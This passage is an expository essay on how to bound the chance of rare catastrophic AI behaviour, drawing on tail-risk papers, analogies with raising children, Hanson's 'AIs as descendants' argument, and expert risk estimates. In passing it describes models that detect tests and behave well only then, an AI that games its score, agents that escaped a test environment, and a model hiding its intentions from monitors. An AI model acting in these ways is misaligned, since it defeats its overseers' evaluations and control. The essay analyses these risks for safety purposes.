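clean trials. For short answers this is affordable. For a task that takes ten hours, it means 30 million hours of running time. A developer could spread that over 100,000 copies and finish in under two weeks, but someone would still have to check the results, and any failure the checkers missed would count as a clean trial.

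The trials must also be realistic. Suppose a model recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in them regardless of its real disposition. Then only 30,000 of the three million trials are informative, and the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

Independence is a harder condition to meet, because every copy of a model has the same dispositions. Suppose testers invent 3,000 situations and run the model 1,000 times in each, with no failures. The repeated runs are good evidence about how much its behaviour varies by chance within those situations. But if the model would misbehave only in a situation the testers did not think of, repeating the same tests will not reveal it. The test has only 3,000 trials as a sample of situations, so it gives a bound of one in a thousand.

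A model's rarest and worst behaviour may well appear only when it has a real chance to escape human control, which a test might not give it. A million copies passing the tests would then be no better evidence of safety than one copy passing, because they are all the same model. Every copy that did get a real chance to escape might misbehave.

Repeated runs are still worth doing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was tried once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was tried 10,000 times. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even 10,000 harmless answers to one request may be weak evidence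 about a slightly different one.

Makers can avoid some of the brute-force testing. Angell and colleagues altered each model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration by giving each harmful answer a weight:

weight = chance of this answer from the original model ÷ chance from the altered model.

Suppose that a model altered to be more harmful gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and that the original model was 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Dividing the altered model's rate of one in ten by 10,000 gives an estimate of one in 100,000 for the original. In experiments, this method needed ten to twenty times fewer samples than direct testing. Parents can't use it to estimate how rarely a child would do something terrible, because they can't make a more wicked version of the same child to test.

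In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) approach rare behaviour in steps. They might find the worst tenth of a model's answers, search among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and repeat. Six steps reach behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance (0.1^6) without millions of trials. But they applied this to endless or repetitive text, which is easy to measure, and they warn that their probabilities depend on the prompts they drew from and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Both methods also require testers to know what kind of failure to look for.

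Parents could learn very little about whether a child is dangerous from his record alone. Suppose a boy reaches eighteen, about 6,570 days, without seriously hurting anyone. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that his daily chance of doing so is below one in 2,190, which still allows for a serious attack every six years on average. His parents trust him far more than that, and they are usually right, because they know what people in general are like and have some idea of why he behaves as he does. Makers of a new kind of mind have to rely much more on tests.

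### The checks on children

Children are also safe to live with because even a child with a bad disposition has little power to do harm. A six-year-old in a rage can break a window. By the time he can drive a car or buy a gun, adults have seen him lie and lose his temper hundreds of times, at ages when this did little damage. Makers could reproduce some of this by giving a new system very few permissions and adding more as it builds a good record.

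But this slow start would depend on security controls, whereas a child starts out weak. An artificial mind may already have an expert's skills when its makers first switch it on, and the Hugging Face agents got out of a test environment that should have held them. A model's good record also belongs to only one version, which its makers may replace within months. Two versions with the same name may have much less in common than a person has at ten and at thirty.

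A slow start is also expensive. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to handle more complex work with less human help, and a company that closely supervised such a system for fifteen years would have nothing to sell. Still, developers can choose to go more slowly. Engadget quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer." Parents don't have to make this choice, because no competitor can raise a child to adulthood much faster than they can.

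School puts children in front of adults who are not their parents, and a teacher may notice cruelty that a fond father has explained away for years. Outside examiners could do the same for artificial minds, and this seems one of the easier checks to copy. Apollo Research has called for third-party assessments of training runs to become standard. OpenAI found that testers could make useful forecasts from public conversations, though these forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Outsiders would do better with more access, which a law could require companies to give.

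The law is another check. If Hanson is right that the law restrains people more than altruism does, it matters less that an artificial mind might lack human kindness. But the threat of punishment would hardly restrain systems with as little to lose as many of the Hugging Face agents had.

For now, the law can act more easily on the makers than on the AI systems themselves. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. This is closer to supervising a family than to punishing a child. It could work well, since companies have money to lose and executives want to avoid prison, but it requires officials to act before the harm is done. Courts rarely intervene that early with parents, and a free country would not want them to do it often.

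Children grow up among adults who outnumber them and were once children themselves, and this is the hardest check to reproduce for artificial minds. A mother can often guess why her son is lying because she told similar lies at his age. Developers can provide enough monitors by using AI systems, and OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use in its public release for signs of misalignment. It is much harder to understand a model as well as a parent understands a child. The nearest substitutes are a model's written reasoning and the patterns of activity inside it, which researchers can already use to detect some kinds of malice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping that reasoning open to monitoring, according to Fortune. Without a standard, companies that keep their models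 readable could lose business to competitors that don't.

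## Would future human generations be just as dangerous to us?

Adults can keep a dangerous child in check because they are stronger and know more, but within a few decades his generation commands the army and runs the courts, and the people who raised it are old. Every generation hands over its power to people whose values it could not choose. Robin Hanson, the economist who calls AIs our descendants, therefore thinks that anyone who fears being overtaken by powerful minds with strange values has much the same reason to fear future humans.

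### Hanson's argument

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can take on a very wide range of values, depending on their culture.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track economic and technological change.
3. Those rates will probably rise a great deal, perhaps more than fiftyfold, in the next century or so.
4. So our human descendants will soon hold values very different from ours.
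5. If this happens fast enough, they will hold them while we are still alive, and they will be more powerful than we are.

Speed matters because fast change can bring very different values within a single lifetime. Suppose the world economy doubles every 25 years, and people's values become alien to those of their ancestors after ten doublings. The change then takes 250 years, so nobody lives to see it. If growth became fifty times faster, the same change would take five years, and someone who lived to eighty at that rate would go through it sixteen times.

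It is hard to see what could speed up growth that much except AI or something close to it, such as the computer emulations of human brains Hanson has described. If nothing else could, then in a future without AI, people alive today would have little to fear from their descendants' values, which would change too slowly to affect them.

Hanson still holds this position. In *AI is Acceleration*, a blog post from February 2026, he writes that most complaints about AI are really complaints about the future, which AI might only bring sooner. He says descendants have always become more capable than their living ancestors, adopted different values even when the ancestors disapproved, and won most of the resulting conflicts. He expects AIs to do the same, and thinks ancestors would need unprecedented power over their descendants to prevent it.

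Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about AI applies equally to any descendants changed by training or selection. As he paraphrases the argument, nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will want once it is far more powerful, and most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Nobody can predict what such descendants will want either, so by the same reasoning they will kill everyone weaker, and we ought to prevent them from existing. He thinks the argument proves too much, because few people would accept that conclusion.

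Some people answered that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. Hanson thinks the difference is much smaller, because culture makes people pliable too. But human descendants have so far inherited nearly the same brain as their ancestors, and the failure to produce a New Soviet Man suggests that teaching can change people only so much. Others answered that AI might change faster. Hanson said he wasn't sure why clock time should matter, but his own argument gives a reason, since descendants with alien values can kill us only if they arrive while we are alive.

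### Two things to fear from successors

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's complaint about "othering" as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

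Successors might kill us, or they might create a worthless future, and either could happen without the other. They might kill everyone alive and then build a civilisation full of joy. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Someone who shared their hopes could call the result a good future despite the killings. Successors might instead respect everyone's property, let the last humans die peacefully of old age, and then fill the galaxy with something worthless, such as paperclips.

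Hanson's latest reply to both fears is *Beware Othering AIs*, from September 2026. He notes that defenders of American slavery wrongly predicted that freed slaves would kill everyone. He also warns that people treated as barbarians may start to act like barbarians. These are good reasons to distrust fear of strangers, but the slavery case is weak evidence about AI because the slaves were human and their owners had every opportunity to know what they were like. Carlsmith points out that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, it isn't prejudiced to worry when Bob gains power.

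Whether AIs will resemble Bob is again a dispute about motives. Hanson argues that makers will design AIs to fit roles that humans now fill. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from this to the claim that AIs will have human-like values. One AI accountant might file correct tax returns because it cared about honesty, and another because mistakes lowered its score. Both would fit the job equally well, and an employer might not notice any difference until the second found a way to change its score.

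### What the treatment of old people shows

Human history is better evidence about killing and dispossession. In most countries, working adults, the group in Hanson's example, pay retired people pensions instead of robbing them. So a group can stay safe long after others stop needing its work. Most humans would be in a position similar to that of retired people if AIs did nearly everything.

If a generation lasts 25 years, about 7,600 human generations have lived since 190,000 BCE, and none is known to have wiped out its elders. By the rule of three, the chance that the next one will do so is below about one in 2,500. But Hanson predicts that values will change faster than ever before, so the most relevant generations are those that grew up amid rapid change. Only about nine have done so since 1800, which raises the upper bound on that chance to roughly 30%.

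There have also been smaller exceptions, as in 1966, when Mao urged Chinese students to attack old customs and ideas, and some of them beat their teachers to death. Hanson writes that ancestors have typically made great sacrifices for their descendants, but this doesn't show how descendants will treat their ancestors, which is where the danger lies.

Workers also leave pensioners alone because many pensioners are their parents, because pensioners can vote, and because workers expect to grow old and don't want to set a bad example for the young. Very little of this applies to an AI, which will never become a retired human. It might worry that a newer model would treat it as it had treated us, which would be a version of Hanson's point that one violent seizure invites another. But AIs could address that worry by protecting obsolete AIs without protecting humans.

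*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives some support to Carlsmith's doubt that laws would go on protecting humans once AIs held most of the power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' work has to keep them reasonably healthy and content, but it would have much less reason to do so if it lived on taxes from AI profits, even if no AI ever plotted against anyone. David Duvenaud, a co-author, argued in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

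A new human generation doesn't create this problem. A society of humans still needs humans to grow food, fight wars and pay taxes, however odd its values are. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they keep their rights without working, but the workers they live among are their children and will eventually retire too.

People could also lose most of what they own without a revolt. In Quillette, Hanson divides the world into AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else, a group that includes almost everybody alive today. If all three groups save and suffer theft at similar rates, wealth will shift away from the last group as AIs become more valuable. If the shift came suddenly, people in that group would lose their wages, and Hanson accepts that most humans might starve without enough charity. He recommends insurance that pays out if AI suddenly takes most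 jobs, though it would work only if those in power still honoured contracts.

He also describes a slower version, in which AIs gradually grow richer than humans under the same rules that now decide which humans run things. People might live comfortably but would no longer be at the centre of their civilisation. If that were permanent, humans would have lost control over society, which would be a catastrophic harm even if nobody broke a law. Power that passes to our grandchildren, by contrast, stays with humans. Hanson could reply that this distinction simply favours our own kind. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what it means for an AI to be a descendant.

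### Descent through culture

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson uses "descendants" literally, in a sense taken from the general theory of Darwinian selection. When a thing tends to cause later things that resemble it and share this tendency, those later things are its descendants. DNA is one way for this to happen. A novel that inspires similar novels also has descendants, and so, technically, does a pebble that knocks other pebbles along in the direction it was rolling. Humans have long passed on much of their behaviour through culture, and AIs now inherit much of that culture. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (Shalizi and Farrell, 2026) also treats AI agents as products of what people have written.

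Hanson infers from this that fear of AI is a misplaced instinct. Evolution made living things wary of rivals and indulgent towards descendants, and future AIs are not yet anyone's rivals. In Quillette, he compares the fear to banning people from leaving Earth in case those in space one day outnumber those on Earth and kill them. But someone with good reason to think the members of a particular colony would return armed could oppose that colony without being hostile to people in space generally.

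*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson treats two lines of inheritance as one. People pass on both genes and memes, which are pieces of culture such as songs, habits and beliefs. AIs are likely to inherit our memes but not our DNA. If they replaced our grandchildren, our genetic line would end, so resisting them would be one line competing with another, not an evolutionary mistake.

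Whether artificial minds count as our descendants has little bearing on how dangerous they would be. Hitler was his parents' descendant in every sense, and he still caused catastrophic harm. People also don't have to want what natural selection favours, as everybody who uses contraception shows. One of Hanson's readers adds that people rarely care about descendants just for being descendants, but care about particular people, and about humanity because of what its members share.

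How AIs inherit traits from us matters if it affects which traits they get. Byrnes traces ordinary kindness to evolved social instincts, which children inherit in their genes. Hanson thinks that whatever makes humans special is in their culture, and that AIs can learn from us how to join civilisation, as children do. If Hanson is right, an AI trained on human writing can inherit what keeps most people from murder. But if Byrnes is right, it may inherit only the stories about kindness, without the instincts that lead people to take them to heart. Another reader pointed out a further difference, that children cannot become unimaginably smarter than their parents.

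Hanson also says the descendants who most deserve indulgence are those that inherit many of our features, need our support, seem likely to spread widely, and do little harm to our other descendants. He thinks advanced AIs will probably meet these criteria. But an AI that killed our grandchildren would fail the last one, so we can't apply the test without first estimating how dangerous the AI is.

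How closely AIs keep resembling us will depend on who selects them. In a passage that a reader quotes below Hanson's 2025 post, Maarten Boudry compares today's AI systems to dogs. Most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which ones reproduce, and developers and customers have similar control over AI. Hanson would loosen that control. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism will drive the evolution of AI culture, and he warns against laws that would tie AI to human culture in the name of alignment. This is hard to reconcile with his assurance that AIs will resemble us, since competition might reward those that abandoned human ways. A reader replied that the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether.

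### If human values will drift anyway

If Hanson is right, our descendants' values would drift even without AI until they built a world we would find worthless. Carlsmith replies that this would give us reason to worry about future people too, without making AI any less worrying. Anyone who wants the future to be good would then have reason to seek more influence over human values as well as over AI.

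Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly any being would be glad that its creators made it rather than something else, even a race we created to maximise suffering. He would ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they left our values alone. Perhaps we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, and he would then be grateful that nobody had prevented its abolition.

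But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. On his account, Aristotle might remain horrified however long we talked to him, so the Greeks' restraint is an odd example to hold up. Carlsmith suspects Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. If so, human values may have drifted less than Hanson thinks, and the future of humanity without AI is also less alarming.

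Carlsmith is still uneasy about control. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. You divert the boulder to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. You have decided what sort of person there will be, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson is right to find something uncomfortable in that, even though you haven't brainwashed Sally, who never existed. He adds that brainwashing is a more serious worry in real AI training, because training does not look like creating a mind from scratch.

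Hanson thinks drift can be harmful. In October 2026, he wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation." He has also said that a worldwide authority that permits only widely approved changes may be worth considering, though he denies that AI is the fundamental problem. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* would rather study value drift thoroughly before allowing much of it, arguing that humanity may have a billion years ahead of it and so should spend more than the next ten years on the question. However, such a pause could become permanent and stifle the future.

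Such a pause would be far easier to impose on the few companies that build AI than on everyone. To stop human values from changing, governments would have to police what parents teach and what teenagers read, everywhere and for generations. So even if human and artificial successors were equally likely to leave a worthless future, it could make sense to postpone the artificial ones while letting people continue to have children.

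## How should a small chance of catastrophe be weighed against many harmless creations?

Postponing artificial minds would also postpone whatever good they could do, and nearly all of them might turn out harmless. The standard way to weigh a likely benefit against an unlikely disaster is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability.

Suppose that a project to build artificial minds would save 800,000 lives, but has a chance p of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected gain and the expected loss are equal when

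p × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,

which makes p one in 10,000. The project is worth the risk if the chance is lower than this, but not if it is higher:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Compared with 800,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | Build |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Build |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | 80,000,000 | Don't build |

A larger benefit justifies a larger risk. If the project would save 80 million lives, the break-even chance would be about 1%.

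If the minds' dispositions are independent, building more of them does not change whether the expected benefit outweighs the risk, because each extra mind adds to both in the same proportion. Suppose the project builds 100,000 minds and each saves eight lives. The break-even chance of catastrophe is then one in a billion per mind, which adds up to the same one in 10,000 for the whole project. But if the minds were exact copies and one dangerous copy could kill everyone by itself, running more copies would add to the benefit but not to the risk.

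This method treats the death of 8 billion people as 8 billion times as bad as one death. Someone who thinks human extinction is infinitely bad would reach a very different conclusion.

### Pascal's wager about AI

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is the best bet even if God probably doesn't exist, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite cost. Leben (2020), in *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager*, constructed a similar argument against creating general AI:

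1. If an event has a plausible chance of causing an infinite loss, that risk outweighs any finite benefit.
2. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
3. There is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity.
4. So the risks of AI outweigh any potential benefits.

Unlike Pascal, who counted every chance above zero, Leben ignores chances below some threshold of plausibility. This lets him set aside fears like that of the chemist Otto Rössler, who filed a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider because he feared the particle accelerator might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

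Leben finds all three premises credible but still concludes that people should build AI. He points out that humanity might also die out because it failed to build a superintelligence that could have saved it. He takes the idea from an Isaac Asimov story in which a civilisation spread across the universe depends on AI to escape the death of the stars. If both kinds of extinction are plausible, he argues, the infinite losses cancel, and the decision depends only on the finite benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease.

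Cancelling the infinite losses is the weakest step in Leben's method. Infinity multiplied by any positive chance is still infinity, so the method treats a 10% chance of extinction from building AI as no worse than a 0.1% chance from not building it. Anyone who cares about extinction should prefer the 0.1%. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that, given a plausible further assumption, people who let infinite payoffs decide their choices will prefer even a slightly higher chance of an infinite payoff to any finite benefit. They expect similar problems for infinite losses. If so, the option with the smaller chance of extinction would be better, and ending poverty would matter only if the chances were exactly equal. The threat in Asimov's story is also very distant, so it is a reason to build superintelligence eventually, but not a reason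 to build it soon.

Leben gives no number for his threshold, and any number would be arbitrary. If the threshold were one in a million, a risk slightly above it would count as infinitely bad, while a risk slightly below it would be ignored. Developers could also get under the threshold by dividing up their work. A thousand independent minds, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of ending humanity, would all pass if regulators judged them separately, although together they carry a risk of one in 10,000.

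The wager does not forbid reproduction as a whole, because extinction would be certain if everyone stopped having children. Births taken together probably do cross any threshold that AI does, since the record of past births could not rule out a 30% chance that someone born in the next century will end humanity. Humanity would survive if a single couple had no child, but the chance that their child would end it is presumably far below the threshold. Judging couples one at a time therefore permits each of them to have children, and judging AI systems one at a time would permit a great many of them.

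If extinction counts as a finite loss, the risk of it can be a reason to limit the creation of artificial minds rather than ban it. Conklin adapted to AI a climate argument by the philosophers Hickey, Rieder and Earl, who recommend lowering birth rates without coercion. They can call for fewer births rather than none because each additional person adds a finite amount of risk. If every plausible risk were infinitely bad, a small risk would be no better than a large one.

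### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

Very large finite stakes cause much the same trouble as infinite ones. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket good for ten years, which works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is

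0.999^50,000,

which is less than one in 10^21. The person will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles has an unattractive consequence. On a reckless theory, we should give up any guaranteed good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. On a timid theory, we should sometimes turn down an enormous increase in the reward because it would slightly lower the probability of getting it. A theory can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

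The same problem arises for losses. Someone reckless about losses would give up every benefit of AI to avoid a one-in-10^30 chance of a large enough disaster. Someone timid about them might refuse to exchange a risk of a vast disaster for a very slightly higher risk of a far smaller one.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the reckless answer, that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh a certain but smaller one. In one of his examples, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on speculative physics that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. The physics has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he notes that people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict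 on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

He also thinks the alternatives are worse. One is to ignore every outcome below some probability, but any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail. Ten happy years could unfold in countless ways, each with a minute chance, and nobody should ignore all of them. Another alternative is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. But then the value of helping people now depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on how well life went in ancient Egypt or in galaxies we can never reach.

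Recklessness has strange results too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that they can never achieve anything of infinite value. Reckless descendants would probably spend nearly everything they had searching for a way to do so instead of building a utopia. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examined the arguments from distant times and places. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, has since defended the Egyptology argument, one of these, against Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

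*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) sets this dispute aside for AI because the probabilities of disaster that people have claimed are "very far from tiny." That is a good answer to the question of whether to develop powerful AI at all. But the probabilities are tiny when a developer considers only one copy or one short task, and adding up the risks of the whole programme is better than ignoring each one.

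### When a low estimate is wrong

A developer might claim to have shown that the chance of catastrophe really is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument for it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The chance of the catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

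where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A.

Suppose that a report puts the chance at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Making the report's calculation even more reassuring would hardly change the answer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance of an error in the physics, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster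 given an error, the risk would be 10^28 times higher.

The chance that an argument contains a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its arithmetic contains a mistake. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

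A safety argument for an AI could fail because the model detected the tests and behaved well only during them. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is about one in 2,000. The project in the earlier example breaks even at a risk of one in 10,000, so this would turn a clear case for building into a case against it.

A second argument can lower the risk a great deal, but only if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Good test results and reassuring written reasoning would not be independent, because a model hiding its intentions could produce both.

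The correction barely changes moderate estimates but lowers very high ones. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence has a 99% chance of killing everyone. If there is a 50% chance that the argument is sound, and a 5% chance of the same disaster if it is not, the overall chance is 52%.

### How much risk is tolerable?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine being in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. Häggström thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI had even stronger reasons for restraint before releasing GPT-5. The possible benefits were far greater than saving five minutes, but far more lives were at stake. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and unlike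 the driver, Altman had asked hardly any of the people he might endanger for their consent.

Häggström would accept a one-in-10^30 chance that a new model ends civilisation, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is harder to accept, because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because of the disputes over tiny probabilities.

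The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept in return for its benefits. He puts his own at 2% because, much as Leben argues, AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to prove that a system is safe before releasing it.

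He also warns against applying a risk limit to each release separately. If each new model had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98^n, which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2%, developers would have to keep the risk from each one to about one in 1,700. Successive models share methods and flaws, so their risks are probably not independent, and the true total could be lower. But limiting the risk of the whole series is still much safer than applying the same limit to each model separately.

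Häggström's closest historical comparison is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable." The project went ahead anyway. Häggström notes a similar caution in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the company wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but that fully understanding these risks would take more research.

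The report on the atmosphere is dated 1946, so it is only indirect evidence of what the physicists believed before the test. They also had a theory of nuclear reactions to calculate from, while developers have no comparable theory of what a new model will do. Still, the comparison shows how little a good outcome proves. The bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the people who set it off did not know that. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without a catastrophe, but that would also have been the most likely outcome if the risk had been 2%.

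Häggström accepts that the medical rule on consent doesn't transfer easily to AI. A doctor needs each patient's agreement, but giving everyone on Earth a veto would stop almost any large project. He instead proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

### What experts estimate

The most detailed recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked a panel of AI experts for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their median answers were:

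| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A tenth of 8 billion people is 800 million, so a 2% chance of killing at least that many means at least 16 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance means at least 80 million. The experts gave a median 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 35% among the general public.

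Other published estimates are much higher. Häggström reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk at 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Long-run estimates range from about 2% to nearly 100%. If the expected benefit were 400 million lives, the break-even chance of killing everyone would be about 5%, so people who disagreed only about the risk could reach opposite verdicts.

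Some of the gap comes from asking different questions. The institute's panel estimated the chance of mass death by a certain date, while Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence. A person could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares and still give a low chance of catastrophe by 2100 if she expected governments to ban superintelligence or thought it was centuries away.

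A question's wording may also influence the answers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the existential threat for granted. Grace and colleagues say they took significant steps to minimise and measure bias.

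RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concludes that existential threat was not their concern. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a small chance of existential catastrophe and still worry more about other problems.

### The cost of waiting

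The best argument for accepting risks this large is that people will also die if we wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure disease and reverse ageing.

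In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds at every age and could expect to live about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would fall to 33%. Even that is far above Aaronson's 2% and the panel's 10%.

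In Bostrom's fuller models, the danger can fall as safety research progresses, and waiting is often the better choice, though usually for less than ten years. He therefore does not recommend launching whenever the risk is below 97%. He suggests that developers might move quickly until they have the capability, then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

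The value of delaying the launch of superintelligence depends on how much safer the delay makes it. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of humanity. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, and every life counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. A year of research that removes a tenth of the risk would justify the delay if the risk is 10%, a reduction of 1 point, but not if it is 2%, a reduction of 0.2 points.

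This calculation, like Bostrom's, counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom once estimated conservatively that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Counting their lives equally would make a year's delay worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about six in a billion. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he says he would not endorse the focus on existing people all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a better view.

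Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people would not accept anything like a 95% chance of death by 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand, and that Bostrom largely ignores such preferences. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery makes this omission more serious, because a heart patient decides for himself whether to take the risk, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk.

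The young also have more to lose. Suppose again that superintelligence would add 20 years to each life. An old man who expects to live ten more years would gain on average by accepting any risk below 67%, while a child who expects 65 more would gain only if the risk were below 24%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. If a few ageing executives and politicians decide when to launch, they may therefore choose a date much too early for everyone else.

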